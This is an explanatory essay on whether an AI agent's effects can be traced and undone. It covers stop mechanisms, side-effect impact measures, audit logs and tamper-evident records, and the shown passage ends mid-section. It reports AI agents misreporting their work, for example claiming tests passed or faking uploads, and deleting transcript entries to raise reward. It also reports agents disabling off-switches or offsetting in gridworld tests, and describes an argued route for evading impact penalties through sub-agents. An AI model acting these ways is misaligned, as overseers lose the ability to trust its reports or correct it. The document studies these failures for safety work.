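# Can everything an AI agent does be traced and undone?

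## The question and the kinds of effect an agent leaves

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, acting on files, databases and online services. Companies use agents to write software, keep office systems running and answer customers. Each task changes something outside the agent, and when the agent makes a mistake or its owner has a change of mind, someone has to find out what it changed and undo it. Work on this problem draws on database design, operating systems, computer security and AI safety research on measuring how far an agent disturbs its surroundings.

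The two questions are whether anyone can list all of an agent's effects and whether anyone can then reverse them. Reversing every effect is impossible, because a person can't unread a message. How close one can get to full reversal, and for which effects, depends a good deal on the details of ordinary software.

### How an agent acts, and why stopping it is not enough

A language model by itself only produces text. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) describes the harness, the program around the model, as a loop. The harness sends the model a prompt, reads the reply, carries out the actions requested in the reply, sends back the results and repeats until the work is done. Each request for an action is a tool call, which might read a file, run a command or ask another company's service to open an account. Any effect of the call remains on a disk or on somebody else's computers, even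 if the model and the harness stop running.

For example, an online shop might ask an agent to move its order records to a new database. The agent copies the records, reformatting dates and renumbering orders to fit. It starts a sync process, a background program that copies changes across every few seconds, so that orders arriving during the move reach both databases. To give this program access, the agent creates a service account (a login for a program, not a person) and issues an API key, a secret string that the program presents in place of a password. It also starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, and instructs it to check delivery addresses. Finally, it emails 200 customers their new order numbers. Somebody at the shop then notices that the numbers are wrong and presses Stop.

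Stopping an agent ends its loop but may not end the command it is running. Joshi interrupted a 30-second command in a harness Joshi had built. The harness immediately returned "aborted before completion", but the command kept running until it finished, in three out of three trials. When the harness's engine crashed instead, the command stopped too, also in three out of three trials.

*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in commercial coding agents, each tested five times. Claude Code's stop tool reported success and removed the task from its list, but the process kept running. Gemini CLI had no stop tool, and its task numbers referred to a wrapper around the process. Codex CLI stopped precisely the right task by sending an interrupt to the terminal session where it was running. Since one agent already does this correctly, this part of the problem looks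 like a matter of engineering.

The rest is harder, because an agent's work spreads over machines with different owners. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) identifies six places where someone could halt an agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs the agent's program, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them and the power supply. The legal study followed the break-in by OpenAI's test agents at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Control of the six places is split among the model's provider, the company deploying the agent, a cloud operator and others. None of the six is sufficient, since tool calls may already be under way when the provider stops the model, and cutting the power may also destroy the logs that an investigator would need. Perez writes, "Pending actions continue; completed changes remain." In the shop's case, the key still works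 after Stop, the account still exists and the emails are in 200 inboxes.

### What the shop has to deal with

| Effect | Where it exists | Who controls it | Record it leaves | What undoing it would mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background sync process | The shop's server | The shop's administrator | An entry in the list of running processes, and perhaps a log file | Ending it and anything it started, then dealing with what it copied |
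| Service account | The new database's list of users | The shop's administrator | An entry in the user list, and usually in an audit log | Deleting the account along with all its permissions |
| API key | The database host's systems, plus every copy of the string | The host can cancel it; anyone with a copy can use it | The host's list of keys, and the agent's transcript (the stored record of its run) if the agent noted the key | Revoking it, so that it stops working before its expiry date, and checking what its holders did |
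| Sub-agent | The shop's server, or a provider's | The harness that started it, or that provider | A transcript of its own | Stopping it, then tracing its effects separately |
| 200 emails | The mail service and the customers' inboxes | The customers | The mail service's log of sent messages | Nothing takes them back; a correction can follow |
| Changed order records | Both databases and their backups | The shop, and the host for backups | A change log, if someone switched it on; old values only if someone saved them | Writing back the old values without erasing orders that came in since |

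Some of these entries are still producing others. The sync process keeps copying bad order numbers while the administrator reads the list, so the list is out of date before it is finished. The sub-agent may be a bigger problem, since it can start things that are not reported to its parent. It can probably also do everything its parent can. In all 45 test runs by Li and colleagues, a sub-agent could write outside its assigned folder exactly when its parent could. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends that shutting down the main agent also send a stop signal to every sub-agent, and that each sub-agent have a time limit so that it shuts down even if it misses the signal.

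The entries also depend on one another. Ending the sync process leaves the key valid for anyone who has a copy, which may include the sub-agent. Revoking the key leaves the account in place and the process still running, where it will fail and perhaps try another route. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) separates revocation, which cuts off access at once, from de-provisioning, which removes an identity and all its access rights. An identity that an administrator has only revoked may stay registered and trusted by other systems, leaving a dormant way in.

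The six rows do not cover every kind of effect. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that keep information between tasks, also counts triggers, which are stored conditions that will cause an agent to act later. If the shop's agent had scheduled the copying to run again at midnight, an administrator who checked the running processes at noon would have found no sign of it.

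### Footprint, restoration, compensation, residue

An agent's *causal footprint* is everything that is different because the agent acted, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline might be what would have happened if the agent had done nothing, though choosing a baseline raises its own problems. The footprint includes changes the shop wanted, such as the records in the new database. A *side effect* is a change the agent caused that was not part of the goal its user gave it. The shop needs the whole footprint to cancel the move, but it can start from the side effects if it is happy with the move and unhappy only about the emails.

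*Enumeration* means listing the footprint's parts, stating the boundary of the search, and estimating what is missing. The boundary and the estimate matter most, because if the shop has a list of six items but doesn't know where anyone looked, it can conclude very little about whether there is a seventh.

*Restoration* returns the affected state to what it was before the agent acted. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three requirements for an exact restoration. Someone must have recorded the earlier state in full, the person or program restoring it must already have the authority to write it back, and nobody outside may have seen or acted on the changed state in the meantime. An audit log can meet only the first requirement. The shop can't meet the third. The administrator may have a perfect copy of the old order numbers and the authority to restore them, but 200 people already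 have an email with the new ones, and after the restoration some of them will call and quote a number that no longer exists.

*Compensation* is a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. The standard case is a refund, which restores the customer's balance but leaves both the charge and the refund on the bank statement. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* (2026) formalizes compensation as a return to a state that counts as the same under a coarser comparison, meaning one that ignores some differences. The people affected have to accept how coarse the comparison is, but they might not.

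Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, sort actions by whether an exact inverse exists, and they class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class any intended delivery of content to outsiders as irreversible, even where the sender can delete the stored message. Neither paper claims that anyone can restore the earlier state. They differ on whether a correction is good enough, which seems to depend on what the email contained. A second email can fix most of the harm from a wrong order number, but it would do little if the agent had sent each customer another customer's home address.

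*Residue* is whatever remains of the footprint after a cleanup, and it can be trivial. Waghmare and Sufi created a table in SQLite, a small database program, with a setting that numbers new rows automatically, and then deleted the table. The database kept an empty internal table that it uses for the numbering. Most owners would accept that, but creating and then deleting the table had not restored the exact starting state.

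### Knowing about an effect and being able to undo it

Listing and undoing are separate abilities, and the shop can have either without the other.

The reformatted dates are easy to undo because the agent saved a copy of the column first, no customer has seen the new format, and the administrator can write the old values back. The shop also knows exactly what happened with the 200 emails, down to the second each one left, but it cannot unsend them, and a longer log would not help. As Zhai and colleagues write, "A better planner cannot unsend an email that has already been delivered."

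An effect can also be easy to undo but missing from every list the shop has. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) gives an example involving credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let their holder act on a system. An agent asks a cloud service for a new credential. The service creates it, but the agent fails before recording it. The recovery software then rolls the agent back to a point before the request, so the agent asks again and receives a second credential. It has no record of the first, which would take seconds to revoke if anybody knew it existed. If the service issues credentials as leases, which expire at a set time unless someone renews them, the forgotten one will stop working even if nobody finds it, but its expiry won't undo anything a holder has already done with it.

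The worst combination is an effect that can be neither traced nor undone. This would happen if the sub-agent got stuck on a badly typed address and pasted the customer's whole record into a free website that tidies addresses. The shop's logs would show, at most, an encrypted connection to that site. The site's owner would have the data, and the shop would have no entry for it on its list and no way to get it back.

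Undoing an agent's effects often requires listing them first, but some methods can remove many effects at once without a list. If the shop wipes its server and reinstalls it from an image taken before the move, it removes every stray process and file on that server, including those that nobody found. However, it also loses everything legitimate from the same period, and any effects outside the server remain.

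### Questions that have an answer

If the shop's owner asks whether everything has been traced and undone, the administrator can only say no or guess. Narrower questions are more useful, and the first step is to limit them to effects within the system's control. *Four conditions for composing plugin-based agents without a host agents* guarantees recovery only for effects in places that the system alone can modify and can restore to their earlier state. This excludes payments, which the system can record but not reverse. *L3M* (2026), which describes software for running agents, has a similar limit. Rewinding an agent restores the files in its undo journal but does not undo web requests that have already left the machine.

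Whether an undo counts as complete can depend on what is included in the state to be restored. Waghmare and Sufi tested the usual way of undoing a saved change in Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code. They checked the branch, the files, the changes waiting for the next save and the markers that Git keeps while a merge of two versions is unfinished. The undo restored all of these for ordinary changes, but when a merge was pending, it restored everything except the markers. If they had left the markers out of their definition of the state, that undo would have looked complete too.

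Whether an effect is reversible also depends on who is trying to reverse it. The administrator can end the process and delete the account, but only the host can restore its own backups, and only a customer can delete the copy in that customer's inbox. According to *Tracking State Footprints* (2026), when an agent wrongly rents machines or triggers a payment, its operators have little beyond compensation and an identifier that stops a repeated request from taking effect twice. The paper proposes that outside services accept a label for the agent's whole task, pass it on to any further service they call, and reverse everything under that label on request, but services that can do this mostly do not exist yet. Rollback is also uncommon in software on the agent's own side. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, only 27 offered any rollback mechanism.

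Whether an effect can be undone also depends on when someone tries. An email waiting in an outbox is as easy to remove as a draft, but it cannot be removed once it is sent. *Cordon* (2026) builds on this difference by separating local changes, which the system can roll back, from actions whose release makes something visible outside, which it has to hold back, audit or compensate for. Other effects can be undone for longer, but not indefinitely, because a host may delete the older backups needed to reverse them. *Tracking State Footprints* suggests that services treat an agent's changes as tentative and cancel them automatically if no confirmation comes. It leaves open how to set the deadline without cancelling legitimate work that is slow.

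The administrator can now tell the owner what can be traced and what can be undone. The list covers every change to the two databases and the server, as far back as their logs go. The administrator can reverse those changes until Friday, when the host deletes the backup from before the move. The host has to check for keys that nobody wrote down. 200 customers will still have an email with a wrong order number, followed by a correction.

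## Deciding what counts as the agent's effect

The logs show the shop's administrator every change to the two databases during the move, but the agent did not make all of them. Customers placed orders, a colleague corrected some prices, and the server deleted old log files on schedule. To identify the agent's effects, the administrator has to compare what happened with what would have happened without the agent, which no log records.

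AI safety researchers faced the same problem when training agents. They wanted agents to do a job without breaking things along the way, but no designer can list in advance everything an agent should leave alone. So they looked for an *impact measure*, a general score for how much an agent has changed its environment, which training can subtract from the agent's reward. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an early research agenda for the field, named "defining a baseline around which changes are being considered" as one challenge. Most of the later work is in reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. The agents in this work mostly move around small grids, which are very different from an online shop, but the same definitions apply.

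### How much detail to count

If every consequence counts, an agent's effects include nearly everything that happens after it acts. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, point out that any action shifts particles and that the differences compound with time. In their example, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. Partly because the AI served apricots instead of biscuits, the voter picks Alice over Bob, and Alice wins a very close election. They would still call the AI's impact low, since all sorts of minor things could have swung an election that close.

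They propose to describe the world coarsely and to compare probabilities. Someone picks millions or even billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Two possible worlds that agree on all of these facts count as the same world. Let V stand for one complete set of answers, X for the event that the AI is switched on, and ¬X for the event that it never is. The penalty is

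R = the largest value, over all V, of | P(V given X) − P(V given ¬X) |

where P is a probability. The AI then maximizes u − μR, where u is its score on the task and μ sets how heavily impact counts. The breakfast adds nothing to R as long as nobody could have predicted which way the apricots would push the vote, because Alice's chance of winning is then the same with and without the AI.

Choosing the facts requires a judgment about what matters. Armstrong and Levinstein leave out the AI's own electricity use, which would always reveal that it was on, but they would allow the whole county's. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023), a review of this literature, repeats Armstrong's warning against choosing facts by physical size. If an AI's actions slightly shifted the planets' orbits over a billion years, the mass displaced would far exceed that of all human beings, so a measure based on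 mass would count the shift as a larger effect than killing everyone.

Choosing which facts count is fairly easy for the shop. The owner cares about order records, accounts, keys, running programs and messages, but not about where on the disk the database keeps a row. A restoration may well put the same rows in different places, and that would not count as residue. But nobody will check facts that were left out, so an owner who forgets stored triggers will miss any copying job scheduled for midnight.

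### Choosing a baseline

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, split an impact measure into a baseline state and a way of measuring the distance from it. At every step the agent receives

r − β · d(current state; baseline state)

where r is the reward for the task, d is the distance and β is the weight of the penalty. They compared three baselines, and each can teach an agent something its designer did not want.

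The simplest baseline is the *starting state*, the world as it was when the agent began. Every later change counts against the agent, even if someone else made it, so the agent gains by preventing other people's changes. Krakovna and colleagues built a grid where a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry person. Under this baseline, some agents took the dish off the belt. In the shop, an agent judged this way might block new orders during the move, because each one takes the database further from where it started. Reinstalling the server from an old image also wrongly treats every later change as the agent's.

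The *inaction* baseline compares the current world with the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. New orders would have arrived anyway, so they no longer count. This is the natural reading of "because the agent acted", but as a training penalty it can lead to *offsetting*, in which the agent cancels the result of its own task. In another grid, an agent earns its reward by taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. Some agents took the vase off, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, an agent at the shop would move the records, collect its reward and move them back.

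*Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) introduced the *stepwise inaction* baseline to prevent this. It compares each action with doing nothing at that one step, given everything the agent has already done. The agent is penalized once, when it rescues a vase, and gains nothing by breaking it later. But this baseline can miss delayed effects. If an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it falls, it would fall even if the agent did nothing. The baseline would miss the midnight copying for the same reason. The usual fix is an *inaction rollout*, which simulates what follows if the agent acts once and then stops, and compares that with a simulation in which it never acts.

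Rollouts also miss some delayed effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) describes an agent that opens the front door to go to the store. If the door stays open, wind will knock over a vase. The rollout penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. Once the agent is outside, the vase breaks by default, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty. The paper recommends running the baseline from the beginning of the task instead, which restores the incentive to offset such effects.

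*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) separates good offsetting from bad by what the agent is reversing. Closing the door is good because the agent only opened it to get to the store. Putting the vase back is bad because the point of the task was to keep the vase intact. By this test, the shop's agent should revoke its API key when the move is over and leave the records where they are. Lindner and colleagues think a diagram of causes and effects could make this distinction automatically when a task has a clear goal state, but they leave open how to make it for other tasks.

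Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If an agent driving on a highway stops acting, the car crashes, so a stepwise penalty measures the distance from a crash. The same problem arises if an agent stops halfway through moving a database. Lindner and colleagues therefore want the baseline to be a safe course of action. But Krakovna and colleagues, in the future-tasks paper, want it to be whatever happens by default, even if that is bad, because the agent does not cause those outcomes.

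The default seems right for working out a footprint, because we can't infer what the shop would have had without this agent from what a hypothetical careful agent would have done. The shop's baseline should then be inaction from the start of the move, with the same new orders and price corrections but no agent. Offsetting, or returning the shop to that baseline, is a fault in an agent that is still earning reward for the move, but it is the job of an administrator who has decided to cancel the move.

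### Measuring the distance

A crude way to measure distance is to check whether the agent can still get back to the baseline. After any irreversible action the answer is no and the penalty is at its maximum, so breaking a hundred vases costs the same as breaking one. Krakovna and colleagues proposed *relative reachability* in 2018 to fix this. It measures how much harder it has become to reach every other state:

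d = (1/N) · Σ max( R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0 )

Here c is the current state, b is the baseline state, N is the number of possible states, and the sum runs over every possible state s. R(b; s) is the reachability of s from b. In a world without chance, R(b; s) equals γ raised to the number of steps on the quickest route from b to s, or 0 if there is no route. The discount γ is 1, or slightly below 1 if longer routes should count for less. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps only the losses, so the agent earns no credit for making some states easier to reach.

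Suppose a world has three yes/no facts: whether a file is present, whether a key is active and whether a message has been sent. That makes eight states. In one step, the agent can remove or restore the file, activate or deactivate the key, or send the message. It can never unsend the message. In the baseline state, the file is present, the key is inactive and the message is unsent.

Without discounting (γ = 1), R is 1 for every state the agent can still get to and 0 for the rest. Sending the message puts four of the eight states out of reach, so it costs 0.5. Creating the key costs 0, since the agent can still get to all eight. With γ = 0.9 the sums are longer:

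| File, key, message | R from baseline | R after sending | Loss | R after creating key | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present, off, unsent | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Absent, off, unsent | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Present, on, unsent | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Absent, on, unsent | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Present, off, sent | 0.9 | 1 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.09 |
| Absent, off, sent | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.729 | 0.081 |
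| Present, on, sent | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Absent, on, sent | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0 | 0.81 | 0 |
| **Average loss** | | | **0.451** | | **0.045** |

The key's 0.045 penalty reflects only the extra step it would take to revoke it, not whether anyone does, so a key that the agent could revoke but never does adds almost nothing to the agent's score. Under the inaction baseline, the agent is at least penalized another 0.045 for every step the key stays on. Under the stepwise baseline, leaving the key on becomes the default once it exists. The agent is penalized 0.045 for creating the key and would be penalized another 0.045 for revoking it, so revoking the key would double its total penalty.

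The formula's penalty also barely grows once there are many effects. If each of the shop's 200 emails is a separate fact, then the penalty without discounting is 0.5 for one email, 0.75 for two and 0.999 for ten. The other 190 together add less than 0.001. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the states people value, which would help, but somebody would have to supply the weights.

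*Attainable utility preservation*, the measure from *Conservative Agency*, replaces states with goals. In the version that Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used, the penalty is

(λ/N) · Σ | Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, no-op) |

where s is the current state, a is the action under consideration and no-op means doing nothing. There are now N auxiliary goals, which the agent is not supposed to pursue and which can be random. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most discounted reward the agent could go on to collect for goal i after taking action a, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

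The vertical bars mean that gains in ability are penalized as much as losses. Turner and colleagues chose this in 2019 with shutdown in mind. An agent that disables its own off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not discourage that. If the auxiliary goals in the three-fact world are to reach each of the eight states once, counting gains raises the key's discounted penalty from 0.045 to 0.090 and the message's from 0.451 to 0.496.

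The future-tasks method rewards the agent for keeping later tasks possible. For each state the agent might later have to reach, it receives γ raised to the number of steps needed from its current state or from the state the baseline would have led to, whichever number is larger. The agent therefore earns nothing extra for making a later task easier than it would have been under the baseline, and has no reason to take food away from a person to save it for later. Krakovna and colleagues proved that in worlds without chance, an agent with no other task can never do better than following the baseline. In such worlds, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

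### Tests on grids and in SafeLife

The main tests of these measures date from 2018 to 2020 and use toy worlds. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues trained agents for 10,000 episodes per grid, repeated this 20 times and scaled the results so that 1 was the best behavior and 0 the unwanted one. On the sushi grid, relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. On the vase grid, discounted relative reachability scored 0 with the inaction baseline, but every measure did well with the stepwise inaction baseline. The researchers set β separately for each case, using a performance score hidden from the agent. The results therefore show what a well-tuned penalty can do, but the shop would have no such score to tune against.

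In 2019, Turner and colleagues ran a wider comparison on five small grids, each with one side effect to avoid. Most of the agents planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The attainable utility agents had 30 random auxiliary goals.

| Agent | Crate stuck in corner | Collision with person | Off-switch disabled | Vase put back on belt | Pallet blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
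| Relative reachability, inaction baseline | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attainable utility, stepwise baseline | No | No | No | No | No |
| The same, starting-state baseline | No | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| The same, inaction baseline | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| The same, losses only | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| The same, without a model to look ahead | No | No | Yes | No | No |

Changing one design choice brought back a particular failure. More surprisingly, protecting its ability to reach five random goals was enough to keep the agent from wedging the crate. Turner and colleagues take this as evidence that an agent able to reach one goal tends to be able to reach others, so protecting a few arbitrary abilities also protects many that people care about.

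*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) presents a harder test, based on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on their neighbors. The agent earns points for building some patterns or removing others, and the side-effect score measures damage to green patterns that earn it nothing. Some levels contain spawners, which create new cells at random, so a single run without the agent is a poor baseline. Wainwright and Eckersley instead sampled 1,000 states from a run with the agent and 1,000 from a run without it, and compared where the cells tended to be. Even when the agent had touched nothing, the randomly generated cells showed a difference of about 10%. Similarly, if the shop's real databases were compared with a simulated week without the agent, nobody could tell the agent's smaller effects from ordinary variation.

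They also trained agents with a simple penalty for every cell that differed from its starting value. This penalty did harm in levels with spawners, because the agents would destroy the spawners rather than let them produce new cells.

In 2020 Turner and colleagues tested the attainable utility penalty on four SafeLife tasks, using a single auxiliary goal derived from a network trained to compress the screen into one number. They compared the penalized agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without the penalty. In the task with spawners, the penalized agent earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward and caused 39% of its side effects. It caused 27.8% of the side effects in an easy static task, and in a more crowded one it caused 63% and earned less reward. In a task about removing cells, it avoided only a quarter of the side effects, and the simple starting-state penalty did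 much better. Using four or eight auxiliary goals made the results worse, which they could not explain. As they increased the penalty's weight, λ, the agent became more cautious and eventually stopped moving.

These tests show that a penalty can reduce damage that nobody described to the agent, though the reduction varies greatly between tasks. The tests also relied on levels that the researchers could rerun without the agent, which a shop can't do with a week of business.

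### Learning to go back

Another approach is to train the agent to undo its work. *Leave no Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues, 2017) trained simulated robots with two policies, or rules for choosing actions. One policy did the task, and the other was rewarded for returning the robot to a state similar to its starting one. Before each action, the program estimated how well a reset would go afterwards. If the estimate was below a threshold, the program blocked the action and switched to the reset policy. A person had to step in only if several resets in a row failed.

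In a small grid, raising the threshold from 0 to 0.4 cut these manual resets by 78% without slowing learning. A simulated robot trained this way to push a puck needed half as many manual resets as one with ordinary training, and eventually earned the same reward. Unlike an impact measure, this method produces a procedure for undoing things. But the agent learns that procedure by practice, sometimes ending in states it can't leave, and the shop can't let an agent practice on its customers' inboxes.

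Another option, which takes fewer resources, is to train a program to recognize irreversible steps. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) describes training a classifier to predict whether a change from one state to another is more likely than the reverse. *Learning to Undo* (2025) argues that the classifier misses slower routes back because it considers only a fixed window of time, and that a single threshold for all actions needs retuning in each new environment. It proposes a running estimate of reversibility, learned from experience, and an explicit rollback operation. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026) is a recent benchmark for learning without resets.

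A classifier of this kind would probably err in the opposite direction from relative reachability on the API key. If it were trained on histories in which agents create keys and nobody revokes them, it would wrongly classify creating a key as irreversible.

### Language-model agents

Nobody can compute attainable utility exactly for a language model with access to a company's servers. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, keep the form of the penalty but replace the Q-values with scores from a panel of reviewers, which can be smaller language models. Each reviewer scores both the action and a cautious default, and the penalty is the sum of the differences between the two scores across all reviewers. The weight λ rises after a bad outcome and falls after a good one. They prove that if the default never does harm and there is feedback on each outcome,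 the long-run rate of bad outcomes settles at or below a target the user sets.

They tested this on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games with notes on which choices are unethical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played and five copies of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reviewed. In ten runs of 100 steps in one game, the player had a violation rate of 21.5% and an average reward of 54.0 without a penalty. With a target rate of 15%, the violation rate was 12.7% and the reward was 55.5. With a target of 5%, the violation rate was 6.2% and the reward was 39.5. Rates also stayed close to their targets in a test with a coding agent.

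This is good evidence that the penalty can steer a language model, but weaker evidence about side effects, because the reviewers judged harm, honesty and fairness, not which future options an action would close off. The method also depends on somebody noticing bad outcomes. If the shop's key leaks and nobody finds out, the controller records a success and becomes less strict. Overman and Bayati also say the method is less suited to very rare catastrophes.

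### Getting around the penalty with a sub-agent

Attainable utility and relative reachability both measure what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel report Armstrong's argument that an agent penalized for becoming more powerful could exploit this by building a sub-agent to take the powerful actions. The agent's own abilities would stay the same, so the penalty would barely change. The sub-agent must be outside its maker's control when it starts to act, since otherwise its abilities count as its maker's. Creating it must not trigger the penalty either, but according to Armstrong this is a weak restriction. The agent could also persuade a human to take those actions.

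If the penalty covers only losses of ability, an agent cannot avoid it by building a sub-agent, because the sub-agent does not help its maker avoid such losses. But this version does not penalize gaining power, and a powerful enough agent can change a great deal while keeping all its options open. It is also the version that failed the off-switch test.

Naiff and Goel discuss fixing this by measuring the state of the world, as Armstrong and Levinstein do with their billions of facts. A change to the customers' addresses then counts whether the agent or its sub-agent made it. Naiff and Goel expect more power to weaken this kind of measure too, though less than it weakens reachability. They also point out that, whichever measure is used, the agent can gain by distorting its own model of the world if that model is used to estimate its impact.

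The shop has reason to prefer the same repair even if its agent isn't trying to evade anything, because a footprint defined by the state of the databases and accounts automatically includes the sub-agent's changes. If the footprint were defined by the parent's actions, somebody would have to trace the sub-agent before its changes were included.

### From a score to a list

With a baseline and a level of detail, the shop can define the agent's footprint as every difference, in the facts the owner cares about, between the shop as it is and as it would have been if the agent had never started. An impact measure can also warn before an action goes ahead, which would have been useful for the emails. In the three-fact world, the measured impact of sending the message is ten times that of creating the key.

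But the administrator can't tell from a score what happened. In the same world, removing the file and creating the key both score 0.045. Calculating the score also requires knowing the complete set of facts and which of them can be switched back, which is what the administrator is trying to find out. A high reachability shows that a way back exists, but the score doesn't include the steps, the password needed to take them or the old contents of the file.

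## Recording what an agent did

To list the agent's effects, the shop's administrator needs records from when the agent was working. These are usually in four places: the agent's transcript, the log of a gateway (a program that passes the agent's tool calls to the tools), the operating system's events on the server, and the logs of outside companies such as the database host.

### One command in four records

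Suppose the agent set up the copying between the two databases with one command, which ran a script it had written a minute earlier. The script fetched the API key from the database host, saved the key in a settings file, started the sync process in the background and printed "sync running".

| Record | What it contains | What it lacks | Who could alter it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript | The command, the words "sync running", the script's text and the agent's reasons | The key, the process number and anything else the script did without printing it | The harness's operator, and the agent if it can write to the folder that holds the transcript |
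| Gateway log | One request to run the command, with the time and the agent's identity | Everything the script did, including its request to the host, which went straight over the network | The gateway's administrator |
| Operating-system events | The script starting, its connection to the host, the new settings file, and process 4812, which is still running | The reasons, the encrypted contents of the connection, and anything on other machines | Anyone with full administrator rights on the server |
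| Host's log | A new key for the service account, the time and the shop's network address | Which program asked for the key, why, and where copies of it went | The host, and anyone whose account can change the log settings |

Only the host's log shows for certain that the key exists. The process number appears only in the operating system's events, and the agent's reasons for the key and the process appear only in the transcript. The administrator has to match the entries by time, address and account name, which gets hard if two agents were using the same account.

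### Errors and gaps

A transcript contains both the tool calls that the harness carried out and the agent's account of them, and that account can be wrong. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) compared agents' reports with the logs of the same sessions. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched the text of the test files. Another reported uploading its changes to a shared copy of the code, but the log showed no upload. In a deployment described in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026), an agent reported searching the Montreal region when its request had named Ashburn. The paper proposes wrapping each tool in a small program that logs the real request to a folder the agent can't write to. Comparing that log with the agent's account then shows which calls the agent hid or made up.

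The list of tool calls can also include calls the agent never made. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) examined 2,334 archived records of agents taking an airline customer-service test. In 68% of them, some of the listed actions came from the grading program, which had replayed the correct solution through the same function that logs the agent's actions. In 58 records, the agent had made no tool calls, but the list showed the entire correct sequence. Final answers may not come from the agent either. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that in 26 of 58 failed runs of one multi-agent system, the model provider's content filter stopped the agent in charge, and the harness then produced an answer that no agent had written.

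Transcripts can also be incomplete. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) reports that agents have deleted entries from their own transcripts when asked to, and unprompted when doing so raised their reward.

A gateway log is harder for the agent to reach, but it can be much too coarse. Theodoro gave an agent a tool that runs a script of many operations in one call, and the agent used it for 86% of its 1,283 actions. The gateway logged each script as one call. An administrator could read the script afterwards, but if it branches on what it finds in the database, the text alone won't show which branch ran.

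With an outside company, the shop may have only the current state to go on, such as the host's current list of keys, which omits anything since overwritten or deleted. In Theodoro's main experiment, whose tasks deliberately included corrections and deletions, the final state showed only about 60% of the agent's actions.

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade protection against tampering in four levels. At the first level, anyone with access can change an entry unnoticed. At the second, the log only accepts additions. The third uses a hash chain, which ties each entry to a short fingerprint of the one before, so changing one entry breaks every later link. At the fourth, entries carry digital signatures that an outsider can check. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares even a careful log of this kind to a logbook written by an aircraft's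 own crew. It proposes adding a hardware component that the operator did not build, as the equivalent of a sealed flight recorder.

None of this shows that the log is complete. As Theodoro points out, an entry that was never written leaves no gap in a hash chain.

### How far a complete list can reach

In security engineering, *complete mediation* means that every action passes through a checkpoint that the program cannot bypass. If the checkpoint also logs each action before allowing it, and blocks any action it can't log, the log contains every allowed action.

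The shop's gateway doesn't meet this standard, because the script contacted the host without going through it. The administrator could fix that by blocking all network connections from the server that bypass the gateway, and by keeping the host's password in the gateway so that no script can log in on its own. Checking actions in advance and keeping a tamper-evident record need not add much delay; Nian and colleagues measured a median of 8.3 milliseconds.

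The resulting list would include every request that left the server through the gateway, but not what the host did in response or what somebody did with a copy of the key on another computer. The host could log every use of the key at a checkpoint of its own, but this would extend the record only as far as companies were willing to keep such logs and share them. Nian and colleagues make the same point about software that checks an agent's actions as they happen, which can observe and block only what happens within its own runtime.

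A complete list also needs enough detail in each entry. Nian and colleagues distinguish *coverage*, the share of actions that appear in the record, from *fidelity*, the share of the necessary details recorded for each one. If the gateway logs every change to an order but not the old order number, it has full coverage, but the administrator still can't restore the old number. A program can check some rules from a log, such as "this tool needs prior approval". Nian and colleagues prove that if the log omits a field that such a rule depends on, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent complied, however many events it contains.

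### Estimating what every log missed

Without a complete checkpoint, the administrator can still estimate how much is missing. Theodoro uses capture-recapture, a method biologists developed to count animals. They catch some fish, mark and release them, and later check how many fish in a second catch have marks.

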